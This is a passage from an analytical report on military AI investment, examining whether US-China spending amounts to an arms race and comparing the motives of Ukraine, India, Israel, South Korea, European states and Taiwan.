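The strategy followed the parade and a late-December Pentagon report, described by DefenseScoop (2025), that China was still investing in military AI, including unmanned systems and surveillance. But Hegseth based the strategy on a presidential order from January 2025, well before the parade or the report. He addressed the strategy to his subordinates, which should make it more candid, but the department published it and clearly expected others to read it. A classified annex may contain much more about China.

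Two of the strategy's seven main projects mention opponents that use AI. One is to test ways of fighting with and against AI systems, and the other is to build better combat simulations. The chatbots and office software would be useful to any organisation with three million staff, whatever China did. On this evidence, rivalry shaped the strategy's general ambition, but the strategy cannot be traced to a particular Chinese move.

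### How American officials describe China

Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026, too late to have prompted Hegseth's strategy. She called China the "most capable competitor" in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as the global leader by 2030, according to ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the assessment gave AI far more prominence than the previous two, though the 2025 edition had already described the same Chinese goal.

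Since at least its 2017 plan, China has aimed to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The Chinese cabinet wrote about leading, while American intelligence officers write about China displacing the United States. Both can describe the same outcome, but the American wording implies that China's gain is America's loss. The cabinet invited that reading by writing of "first-mover advantage" and the "commanding heights" of AI.

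Gabbard was more cautious about what China would do with its strength. She said China was building forces to deter and disrupt American forces in its region and to seize Taiwan if necessary, but would probably seek conditions for peaceful reunification. She also said it was critical for people to remain in control of AI, two months after Hegseth told his staff to put speed first.

President Trump has described the rivalry less consistently. Rendall and colleagues note that in September 2026 he insisted the United States was leading China and would continue to. In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. He was talking about AI in general, and a remark to the press is weak evidence of what drives policy. But if American models are some months ahead, his condition would allow the country to give up some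 or all of that lead. A government that followed this standard would have more room for testing than Hegseth's strategy implies.

### What Chinese writers fear

Wang and his co-authors reviewed more than 100 articles that PLA-linked journals and newspapers published between January 2024 and July 2025. Many were about using AI in "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to hitting it, and the PLA's main newspaper ran one or two articles a month on the subject. The articles' writers worried about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI. They also feared that an enemy could exploit hidden flaws in the PLA's software, and that AI could trap commanders in "information cocoons" and lead them to make bad decisions.

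The PLA authors paid little attention to escalation or to AI acting outside human control. Wang and his co-authors suggest that these may be blind spots. But PLA authors may discuss these risks elsewhere, since a military journal may not welcome an article on how the army could lose control of its weapons. Hegseth's strategy is similar in that it mentions such risks only to rank them below the risk of delay.

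Chinese civilian scholars do write about these dangers. In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026), who teaches at Peking University, shares the fear that AI could expose the weaker country's nuclear forces to attack. Qi thinks that both countries fear falling behind, that each sees the other's new systems as pressure to do more, and that they could "win the race but lose security".

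Qi thinks the situation is worse than the pure security dilemma it resembles, because both countries also want to use AI to change the balance in their own favour. This view fits the evidence better than the official accounts do. China says it does not seek an AI arms race, but some of its military writers want to open a gap with developed countries. The Pentagon's stated aim is dominance, even though it presents its haste as a response to a race.

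China also fears that the United States will cut off the technology it needs. In April 2018 Washington banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a large Chinese telecommunications company, which soon had to stop most of its business. The next month, Xi told Chinese scientists that the country could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. China's 2023 proposal for governing AI worldwide opposes the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains, a clear reference to American export controls.

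China was already trying to make its own AI chips before the American restrictions. The 2017 plan had listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses, and the Chinese company Cambricon had launched a deep-learning processor in 2016. The restrictions probably made this effort much more urgent, as the parade did on a smaller scale with Anduril's drones.

### What secrecy hides

Most of this evidence comes from what governments chose to publish, and it cannot settle some of the most important questions. Both countries keep their budgets largely secret. The PLA's open requests for proposals leave out secret purchases, and its journals may not reflect what its units do. Wang and his co-authors warn about this problem and checked the journals against reported cases of the PLA using AI.

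The missing papers could change this conclusion in either direction. If the annex to Hegseth's strategy lists Chinese systems and assigns a project to counter each one, the strategy is more of a reaction to China than it looks. If Chinese planning documents show that the PLA ordered its combat drones before it knew of the American ones, the two programmes were parallel even though the aircraft look alike.

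The two governments know more than the public does, but they also have to guess at what their rivals are building. American, Chinese and Russian intelligence officers look for evidence in each other's factories, parades and arms deals. If a government mistakes a rival's independent modernisation for a response to its own weapons, it may speed up its own programme and give the rival a real reason to respond.

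## Whether military AI spending amounts to an arms race

If the United States and China are driving each other's military AI programmes, their spending should eventually reflect it. Hegseth and many journalists already call the competition an "AI arms race". Political scientists usually define an arms race more narrowly, in a way that can be tested against budgets, at least in principle.

### Wallace's test

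Michael Wallace's 1979 article *Arms Races and Escalation* defined an arms race as simultaneous and abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries, driven by their military rivalry rather than unrelated domestic causes. Under this definition, the countries must also be roughly comparable in strength, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other.

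Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10 per cent, sometimes 20 or 25 per cent. Other scholars use different thresholds or none, but most look for an unusually rapid increase. A country that simply modernises its forces is not in an arms race by this definition, even if it has a rival in mind.

Scharre applied the test for an arms race to AI in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* in 2021. He thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about strength and interdependence, but that military AI did not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget.

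AI spending can grow very fast, but its small share of the budget limits how much it can add to the total. If the rest of the 2020 budget had grown by 4.5 per cent, AI spending would have had to grow almost ninefold in a year to bring total growth to 10 per cent.

### What the United States has requested

American military budgets have since grown much faster. According to the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the total rose 17 per cent, from $861.9 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1,009.1 billion in fiscal 2026. The administration requested a further 44 per cent increase, to $1,450 billion, for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

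AI is not the main cause of this growth. The department requested $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect its forces, and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. Even if all of that money were new, it would make up only about a quarter of the requested increase. Rivalry with China also does not explain other parts of the request, such as $29.9 billion to repair barracks and other run-down buildings and $870 million for school vouchers for service members' children.

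AI's share of the budget depends heavily on what one counts:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Share of total budget |
|---|---|---|
| AI research, fiscal 2020 estimate | $5bn | 0.7% |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems, 2026 request | $13.4bn | 1.3% |
| AI research and adding AI to existing systems, 2027 request | $9bn | 0.6% |
| AI, command networks and autonomous systems, 2027 request without one-off money | $27.3bn | 2.5% |
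| The same, with one-off money | $112.5bn | 7.8% |

On the narrowest count for 2027, the share is about what it was in 2020. On the broadest, it is 11 times as large.

The sharpest rise is in the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group for fiscal 2027, up about 24,000 per cent from the $225.9 million it received in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme.

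All but $1 billion of the group's money, or $53.6 billion, was to come from a one-off bill. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) allocates $16.9 billion of this to buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defending against them, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.3 billion to people, training and upkeep. Only $4.5 billion, about a twelfth of the bill's share, is for the software that lets autonomous systems work together.

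### What Congress is likely to approve

The administration planned to pass the $350 billion in one-off money through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The bill was to supply $46 billion of the AI request and $39.2 billion of the autonomous systems request. But Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated", according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*, and Democrats then won both chambers in the November midterm elections.

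On 5 December 2026, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, said that reconciliation was no longer the path to a $1.5 trillion defence budget for the coming year, though he still hoped to reach that figure by "different vehicles" (Defense Daily, *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion*). Congress has passed a stopgap that freezes spending until 11 December (Hadley, 2026, *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold*). Representative Joe Courtney expects the stopgap to continue into March, with exceptions for urgent programmes (Defense Daily, *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*).

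The Pentagon's $54 billion request for autonomous systems is about four times its 2026 request, but most of it is one-off money that depends on a bill Congress will probably not pass. Without that money, the request falls to $14.8 billion, only 10 per cent more than the 2026 request.

Some increase in funding for the autonomous warfare group is likely anyway. The House committee approved $1 billion for the group, more than four times what it received in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for it.

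The regular budget of $1.1 trillion, which both committees broadly support, would be 9 per cent above the 2026 total before inflation, slightly below Wallace's threshold. Growth would average 13 per cent a year over two years before inflation, and close to the threshold after inflation.

Even the 17 per cent rise in 2026 came almost entirely from one-off money that Congress had approved in 2025. The regular budget rose by 1 per cent, which was probably a cut after inflation. The rise also reflects money approved, not necessarily money spent. In February 2026, some Democrats complained that the Pentagon had largely failed to account for the one-off money, according to Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026). Senator Chris Coons wanted an explanation of the first $150 billion before anyone asked him for another $450 billion.

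### What China spends

China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 per cent in each year from 2023 to 2025, and by about the same after inflation, because Chinese prices barely rose. That growth is faster than Wallace's normal rate but well short of an arms race.

The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 per cent more than it announces. This gap affects estimates of China's total spending more than estimates of its growth. If China always hid the same proportion of its spending, the official growth rate would still be correct. Actual growth could be 10 per cent, rather than the official 7, only if hidden spending grew faster than the official budget.

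Estimates of China's military AI spending are much rougher, and the best-known ones are old. Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of CSET estimated in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019) that China spent between $0.3 billion and $2.7 billion on defence AI research in 2018. Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, also of CSET, used a different method in *Harnessed Lightning* (2021). They extrapolated from 343 AI contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020, and estimated spending of more than $1.6 billion a year.

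The gap between these estimates is not evidence of growth, because one covers research and the other covers purchases. Public contracts also leave out anything the PLA buys in secret. Figures like these cannot show whether China has, for example, doubled its military AI spending since 2020 or increased it tenfold.

Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides at once. Growth in American military spending is near or above his threshold, depending on the year and on what Congress approves, but China's is not, so by his definition the two countries are not in a general arms race. They may be in a race confined to military AI, since American spending on it is growing quickly from a small base, but nobody can establish this without better figures on Chinese spending.

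### Why the totals are unreliable

American figures have problems too, including the lack of a long official series. The Pentagon first made autonomy a separate budget category in its 2026 request, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request* (Sherman, 2025) shows how widely the department scattered the money.

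The category also covers more than AI. Of the $13.4 billion, $9.4 billion was for unmanned aircraft, including remotely piloted ones, and $1.2 billion was for autonomy software and related technology, according to DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech*. CDO Magazine (2025) described the whole sum as investment in AI and autonomy, but listed only $200 million separately for "AI and automation technologies".

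Even official documents can be hard to reconcile. The overview book lists $20.6 billion for countering drones, while the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a set of briefing slides, lists the same amount for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems".

Some military AI spending is secret. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", but the details are classified. Other spending is part of larger programmes, so software that helps a fighter jet recognise targets may appear only in the cost of the jet. These gaps lower the published total, but counting ordinary drones and radio networks as AI raises it.

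Commercial spending is the hardest to classify. The Pentagon's budget would include the price of using Claude, for example, but not what Anthropic spent to develop it. An army can therefore gain much better AI without spending much more. Scharre points out that including private investment would make the total far larger but weaken the case for calling the competition an *arms* race, because most of that money has nothing to do with weapons.

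### Richardson's model

Perfect figures would still not explain why spending had grown. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pioneer of weather forecasting, devised the classic model of how two rivals' budgets affect each other. His book on it, *Arms and Insecurity*, came out in 1960, after his death. In a simple form, each country's spending changes every year as follows:

Change in spending = (reaction × rival's spending) − (cost × own spending) + *g*

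The reaction number measures how strongly a country responds to its rival's spending. The cost number measures how much the burden of its own spending holds it back. The last term, *g*, is the pressure to arm regardless of what the rival spends. Richardson had grievances and ambitions in mind, but *g* can also include domestic pressure, for example from arms companies.

Suppose that reaction is 0.4, cost is 0.8 and *g* is 2 on both sides. If each country spends *x*, spending stops changing when 0.4*x* − 0.8*x* + 2 = 0, so it settles at 5. If neither country reacted to the other, it would settle at 2.5, so half of what they spend comes from reacting to each other.

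| Reaction on both sides | Where each country's spending settles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 20 |
| 0.8 or more | It keeps growing |

A modest increase in suspicion may thus raise spending only a little when reactions are weak, but a great deal when they are already strong. In practice, a country in the bottom row would eventually run out of money or go to war.

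The model also shows a weakness in judging a race by growth rates. Suppose two countries spend 2.5 each and then begin to react to each other at a rate of 0.4. Their spending rises to 3.5, 4.1, 4.5 and 4.7 over the next four years, so annual growth falls from 40 per cent to 17, 9 and 5. By the fourth year their growth looks nearly normal, although rivalry still accounts for almost half of their spending. Wallace's test can therefore detect the start of a race but may miss the higher spending that continues after growth slows.

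High spending on both sides also does not prove that they are reacting to each other. If neither country reacted at all but *g* were 4 instead of 2, each country's spending would again settle at 5. An outsider who saw only the budgets could not tell whether the two countries were rivals or just had powerful arms industries.

Domestic pressure in one country can also set off a real reaction in the other. With reaction still at 0.4, suppose *g* rises to 3 in one country and stays at 2 in its rival. The first country's spending settles at about 6.7, and the rival's rises from 5 to about 5.8 even though its own *g* has not changed. If American companies won larger drone budgets for their own reasons, China might still have to respond to the drones.

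### What tests of past rivalries found

Statistical tests of Richardson's model have given mixed results. Paul Dunne, Eftychia Nikolaidou and Ron Smith, in *Arms Race Models and Econometric Applications* (2003), found evidence that India and Pakistan reacted to each other's military spending, but little evidence that Greece and Turkey, also old rivals, did. Researchers who studied the Cold War often found that a superpower's previous budget predicted its next one better than its rival's spending did.

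This is some evidence for habit and domestic politics, but it does not rule out rivalry. Soviet figures were unreliable, and planners may respond to what they expect a rival to build rather than to last year's spending. Also, once both countries in the model have settled at 5, neither budget changes, so a statistical test has no change to detect even though each country is still arming against the other.

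Wallace was more interested in whether arms races lead to war. He examined 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. An arms race had preceded 28 of them, and 23 of these ended in war, compared with three of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. In 1983, Paul Diehl combined such cases, measured build-ups differently, and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. An arms race may be a warning sign of war, but a much less reliable one than Wallace's original figures suggest.

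### Whether AI is too general to race in

Horowitz and the political scientist Heather Roff object to the phrase "AI arms race" regardless of what the budgets contain. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, used across the economy rather than in a single weapon. Roff says the phrase "misrepresents the competition going on among countries".

Scharre agrees and, like Ding, thinks that civilian uses of AI could matter more than military ones in the long run. Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, more than doubled their output per person between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by 7 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 per cent of the world's land. A government worried about falling behind in this way should probably care more about AI in its factories and hospitals than about how much its rival spends on drones.

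The objection that AI is a general-purpose technology is convincing for AI as a whole but weaker for particular weapons. Britain and Germany used steel and steam engines throughout their economies before 1914, yet they still had a race in battleships. Hatz notes that scholars who reject the label for AI competition in general accept that this competition could include an arms race in military applications. Armed drones are a plausible candidate for such a race because governments can count them, buy them in bulk and compare them with a rival's.

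The $46 billion that the Pentagon wants for data centres and other AI infrastructure is harder to classify, because the same computers could be used to plan air strikes or process invoices. Counting all of it as arms spending would exaggerate the race, but excluding it could leave out much of what makes the weapons effective.

Some writers use the term more loosely. Kempkey and colleagues think "arms race dynamics" are already observable in military AI. Biologists also speak of arms races between predators and prey, which keep adapting to each other without either gaining a lasting advantage. Scharre finds this sense useful for describing a competition in speed, even though it does not fit Wallace's definition. The looser usage is acceptable, but it does not imply that military budgets are spiralling.

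### A security dilemma without an arms race

Scharre prefers to call the competition a security dilemma, which does not require fast growth in spending. A state can frighten its rival by changing what it buys. Suppose its military budget is 100, growing at a normal 4 per cent a year, and it spends 1 on drones. If it moves another 2 into drones each year, its drone spending rises from 1 to 7 in three years. The rival has to plan for those drones, and slow growth in the total budget will not reassure it.

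The Pentagon has considered this kind of shift. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said in June 2026 that the department might give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones if the one-off bill failed. By Wallace's measure, Congress would then have slowed the growth in military spending, but Chinese planners might see just as many drones.

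Some of the most worrying changes in military AI could save money. An army that shortens its tests spends less on testing, and one that lets machines fire without human approval may need fewer operators. A software update that lets a drone pick its own targets may not need a new budget line. A treaty that limited only military spending would not restrict any of these changes.

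## Why other states invest in military AI

The rivalry between the United States and China has so many causes that it is hard to tell which one drives investment in military AI. Comparing more states gives a better test of realism. If outside threats drive investment, states with acute rivalries should invest earlier than safe ones and spend more relative to their means.

Evidence from drones partly supports this prediction. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) compiled the first systematic data on the spread of drones and found that countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek them. But democracies and autocracies were also both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mix the two, and a country's technological capacity strongly predicted whether it would get the most sophisticated models.

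Military AI spending is harder to compare across countries. In early 2024, known spending ranged from a few hundred thousand dollars a year in some countries to nearly $5 billion in the United States, but governments counted such different things that these figures are a poor guide to their relative effort. What each government did after a war or a new threat, and the reasons it gave, are a better guide.

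| States | Main driver | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | A war already under way | Russian ambitions from before 2022 |
| India and Pakistan | A security dilemma, made worse by a territorial dispute | India's fear of domination by more advanced countries |
| Israel and Iran | Wars already under way | Iran's shrinking forces and its fear of human error |
| South Korea | A shortage of soldiers beside a hostile neighbour | Doubts about the United States |
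| European members of NATO | Fear of abandonment by an ally, combined with fear of Russia | Arms exports and fear of missing out |

### Russia and Ukraine

In 2014 Russia's military planners set a goal of making 30 per cent of its combat power autonomous by 2025, according to The Indian Express, but its ground robots did badly in Syria. The war in Ukraine produced more useful results. Human pilots originally steered Russia's Lancet attack drone to its target, but the drone now carries a small Nvidia computer that can recognise targets in the last phase of flight, as Kempkey and colleagues note.

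Ukraine's experience suggests that a threat alone is not always enough to make a state invest in military AI. It had been fighting Russian-backed forces since 2014, yet it built up its drone industry only after the full-scale invasion of 2022. By September 2024 its Avengers software, which searches drone video for military equipment, was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week. According to Ukrainian figures in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026), systems trained on the same data now analyse more than 100,000 video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

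Jamming gave both armies a practical reason to want autonomy. A jammer can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, but a drone that steers itself over the last stretch to its target no longer needs the link. In 2025 the American-German company Auterion supplied Ukraine with 33,000 AI kits that can follow a moving target from up to a kilometre away, according to the Russian trade press report *Западные военные БПЛА на ИИ станут обучать на украинских боевых данных* (CNews, 2026).

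This is not a security dilemma, because each government already knows the other is hostile. Both also learn quickly how useful a new weapon is. Kempkey and colleagues find that the war has cut development cycles from years to months. Combat also exposes unreliable weapons, at least when soldiers can see the faults. They will soon notice that a drone keeps missing tanks, but they may not notice that it has hit a civilian's car.

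### India and Pakistan

In May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, and the two countries fought for four days. Both used drones, which they had not done in earlier conflicts. Kumar and Mishra (2026) report in *One year of Op Sindoor* that India then raised its defence budget by 15 per cent, from ₹6.81 trillion to ₹7.85 trillion, after years in which it had shrunk as a share of the economy. Pakistan had raised its military budget by about 20 per cent in June 2025.

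India spends part of its defence money on drones and AI. The army has set up drone platoons across hundreds of infantry battalions, and India is adding AI to its air defences to assess threats, according to Indian Defense News' *India's Military Modernisation Blitz After Sindoor Signals Future War Doctrine* (2026). But India's largest purchases are more conventional, including 114 Rafale fighter jets.

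India's plan for an air defence shield over its cities and military sites by 2035 could create a security dilemma. Pakistan is much smaller and relies partly on missiles to deter India, so it may fear that the shield would make India feel freer to attack. Its obvious response would be more missiles and drones. As with Taiwan, better information about each other's weapons would not end the rivalry, because both countries claim Kashmir.

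India's defence spending has risen after wars and border tensions since independence and tends to fall back once a crisis eases, according to Business Standard's *India's reactive defence spending* (2026). Realism explains the rises more easily than the falls, since Pakistan and China remain rivals in quiet years. India seems to respond partly to how vivid a threat is.

India's interest in military AI also predates the conflict. By early 2024 India already had a defence AI council and a project agency, and it was worried that more advanced countries would use AI to dominate it. In *Militarising Neighbourhood, Accelerating Global AI Arms Race, Lessons Drawn From Operation Sindoor*, Debroy (2026) interviewed the retired general Shankar Prasad before the budget. Prasad wanted the budget to reflect the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran as well as India's own shortfalls against Pakistan.

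### Israel and Iran

Realism should easily explain why Israel and Iran would invest in military AI, because each regards the other as a threat to its existence. It explains less well why Israel first made heavy use of AI against a much weaker enemy, in May 2021, when its army used AI to help choose targets in Gaza. The immediate problem, as with Maven and Islamic State, was too much surveillance data, which a state can have whether or not it has a powerful rival.

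Iran is interested in military autonomy partly as a way to avoid human error. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing everyone on board. Iran has considered more automation in response, though many governments worry that machines will make such mistakes. Iran also hopes that machines can make up for an ageing population and smaller armed forces.

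War has since become the main reason Israel and Iran invest in military AI. They fought each other for 12 days in June 2025, and the American air campaign against Iran began eight months later. Each now has good evidence of what the other's weapons can do and little doubt that the other is hostile. Reassurance would therefore achieve less than in a pure security dilemma.

### South Korea

South Korea's defence budget for 2027 is a record 72.6 trillion won ($54.7 billion), 7.3 per cent more than in 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Defense budget for 2027 at record 72.6 trillion won* (2026). The government had asked for an 8.2 per cent increase. Parliament trimmed it mainly because a stronger currency had made foreign weapons cheaper, so the smaller increase does not mean that South Korea felt safer.

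South Korea's draft defence budget raised spending on drones by almost 20 per cent and included a plan to train half a million "drone warriors", according to Defense News' *South Korea supercharges defense budget to record levels* (2026). The defence ministry said it was moving from "manpower-heavy forces" to a "technology-centered military" partly because it has fewer conscripts, The Korea Times' *Defense ministry seeks 8.2% budget increase for 2027 amid OPCON transition* (2026) reports.

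South Korea's shortage of soldiers would matter much less without North Korea, because a country with friendly neighbours could let its army shrink. If South Korea had plenty of conscripts, it could meet more of the threat with people. The two causes work together, so it makes little sense to divide the drone budget between them. North Korea adds to the pressure by publicising its own progress. It said that a torpedo system and a hypersonic missile it tested recently both used AI, according to The Jakarta Post's *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026).

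States can also respond to a shortage of soldiers without relying on drones. South Korea, for example, plans to raise the number of full-time reserve posts from 3,700 to 7,000 and to give some non-combat work to private companies.

South Korea also worries about its American ally. In August 2026 President Trump called planned joint exercises "totally inappropriate and hostile" and said he would scale them back. South Korea wants to command both countries' forces in a war on the peninsula, a role the United States now holds. It is raising spending on taking over command and on self-reliance by 32 per cent, more than four times as fast as the whole budget.

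### European members of NATO

Doubts about the United States matter even more in Europe. The Indian Express reports that France, Germany, Britain and Poland are rearming amid uncertainty about the Trump administration's commitment to NATO. The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in the 1980s that allies fear both being abandoned in a war of their own and being dragged into someone else's.

Fear of abandonment can make a state arm even when its enemy has not changed. Suppose a country needs 100 units of strength to deter its neighbour, and an ally has promised 60. If the country is 95 per cent sure of the ally, it can expect 57 units on average and must supply 43 itself. If its confidence drops to 60 per cent, it can expect only 36 and must supply 64, about 50 per cent more than before. A cautious government might plan for no help at all. The neighbour did nothing to cause this build-up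 but may respond to it, so an ally's careless remark could start an arms spiral.

Even a sincere promise to defend an ally may not deter an adversary. Kempkey and colleagues cite a study by Paul Huth of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defending an ally. In 41 per cent of them, the adversary escalated anyway.

Germany's purchases fit this explanation fairly well. In February 2026, its parliament approved the country's first large order of AI-guided strike drones, worth about €536 million (Ranjan, 2026, *Algorithms are the new ammunition. Atmanirbharta now means owning the code*). That was four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine but only 13 months after Trump returned to office. The timing is not conclusive, because Germany also needed time to see which drones worked in Ukraine. And without the threat from Russia, Germans would have much less reason to care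 whether the United States would defend them.

A state that fears abandonment should also want to make its own AI. Germany, France and Britain treat military AI as something their own industries must be able to supply. But the British army uses software from Palantir, which makes it more dependent on an American company. Britain may think the software is worth the risk, or it may trust American suppliers more than it trusts the American government.

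### States that do not match their threats

Some safe countries also invest in military AI. Spain is far from Russia, and although its security strategy mentions China, this has had little influence on its military AI. It mostly follows NATO and the European Union, and the EU helps pay for some of the work. France has its own nuclear weapons, but it is also a major arms exporter and fears missing out on a new technology. In both cases, the pressure to invest comes more from partners and competitors in the arms market than from enemies.

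Singapore is wealthy and has no rival as hostile as North Korea, but its leaders have long worried about the vulnerability of a small state. It published principles for military AI in 2019 and has since created a digital branch of its armed forces that includes an AI centre. One reason for its interest, shared with South Korea, is that machines could free up scarce soldiers.

Estonia is threatened by neighbouring Russia and famous for its digital government, but it had invested little in military AI by early 2024. Its military was conservative and concentrated on filling immediate gaps. This suggests a problem with the simple realist prediction that threatened states will invest in military AI. A government that fears an attack next year may prefer proven artillery shells to software that might work in five years. A threat can therefore raise total military spending while delaying investment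 in AI.

A threatened state can spend far less on defence than its government wants. In May 2026 Taiwan's opposition parties, which control the legislature, approved NT$780 billion ($24.8 billion) of special defence spending instead of the NT$1.25 trillion the government requested (Chin, 2026, *Legislature passes defense budget bill*). The bill paid only for American weapons. It left out AI to speed up kill chains, a planned air defence system and support for local arms makers (Chung and Chin, 2026, *Cabinet mulls new special bill*). Opposition politicians said they were guarding against debt and waste.

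Taiwan recovered some of this money later in the year. In August the legislature passed the annual budget 266 days late, with all NT$63.4 billion for drones intact (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes 2026 budget after record delay, drone budget intact*, 2026). Two weeks later it authorized up to NT$240 billion more, mainly for unmanned vehicles made in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026). The two special bills total about four-fifths of the original request. Taiwan is investing, but later than a realist would expect given the danger.

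Across all these cases, fighting predicts a sudden increase in investment better than a long-standing threat does. Threat also doesn't explain well which states invested first. The United States was well protected when it started its Third Offset Strategy in 2014, while Ukraine was far more exposed and had developed far less military AI. Offensive realists can explain this as a great power protecting its lead, while Fuhrmann and Horowitz would point to American technology. Both explanations are probably right, since a state needs a motive and the means to invest.

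### How the lessons spread

Ukraine's wartime experience has spread widely partly because the country fears that its allies will abandon it. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called its combat data one of its "cards" in dealing with allies, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Ukraine opened the data to allies in March, hoping to get better AI and keep their interest and funding, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*.

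In August Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to the platform that holds the Avengers data. Up to 12 British companies may train AI there on 5 million frames of real combat but cannot take the data away, according to *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026). Other footage is spreading through companies. One of them, Enabled Intelligence, plans to train AI for drones on 500,000 hours of video from the war, according to *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026).

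Companies pass on experience as well as data. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) describes a small Palantir team in Kyiv that adapts the company's software to the needs of the front. Palantir also builds Maven, so the United States can learn from a war its own forces are not fighting.

Russia's partners are learning too. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network in which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons and parts. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian drone factory. Russia uses Iranian-designed Shahed attack drones in Ukraine, and lessons from the war there improve the versions that Iran gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. In March 2026, Iran was using lessons from Ukraine as it fired Shaheds in large numbers, and four Middle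 Eastern countries asked Ukraine for help and received its anti-drone specialists.

These lessons may not suit every military. Software trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields may be much less useful in a naval war around Taiwan. Privacy and data-sharing rules would also probably stop most NATO countries from combining information as freely as Ukraine does.

### Whether this makes a great-power war more likely

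Kempkey and colleagues think it is almost certain that smaller wars speed up the development and spread of military AI. They are much less sure that this makes a war between great powers more likely. The main dangers would be the familiar ones of first strikes and hurried decisions. Arms races are most dangerous between states that are already rivals, such as the United States and China.

There are good reasons to doubt each step. Drones in Ukraine have mostly helped defenders, which could discourage attacks. Many states might have bought the same systems without the example of Ukraine, and an arms race can end in deterrence instead of war.

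One of their models treats the effect of smaller wars as a multiplier on the existing risk. For example, if the great powers had a serious crisis every five years on average, and 5 per cent of these crises led to war, the risk would be 1 per cent a year. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise it to 1.5 per cent. If leaders learn that attacking is futile, the multiplier could instead be 0.9, which would lower the risk to 0.9 per cent. Kempkey and colleagues expect an increase, which they call "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest", but they do not estimate its size.

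No proxy war during the Cold War became a war between the superpowers, but there were many near misses, so the period is an imperfect guide to future crises. Between 1977 and 1984, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, nearly three a week, and someone had to assess each one before ruling it out. If AI leaves less time for such checks, the good record of those years may be of little use in predicting how the next crisis will end.

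## Explanations from domestic politics, industry and prestige

Taiwan was slow to pay for military AI despite facing a severe threat, while Spain invests in it despite facing only a mild one. Such mismatches are a reason to look inside states for explanations, including company profits, rivalry between armed services, the technology's usefulness, prestige and economic policy. People who favour these explanations can accept that states have enemies, but they disagree with realists about what to expect when domestic motives and outside threats favour different decisions.

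| Explanation | What it predicts | What a realist would expect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Company profit | Policy changes when different companies gain influence, even if the threat is the same | Policy changes when the threat does |
| Rivalry between armed services | Each service buys AI that supports its existing weapons and resists AI that would replace them | Money goes to whatever best counters the enemy |
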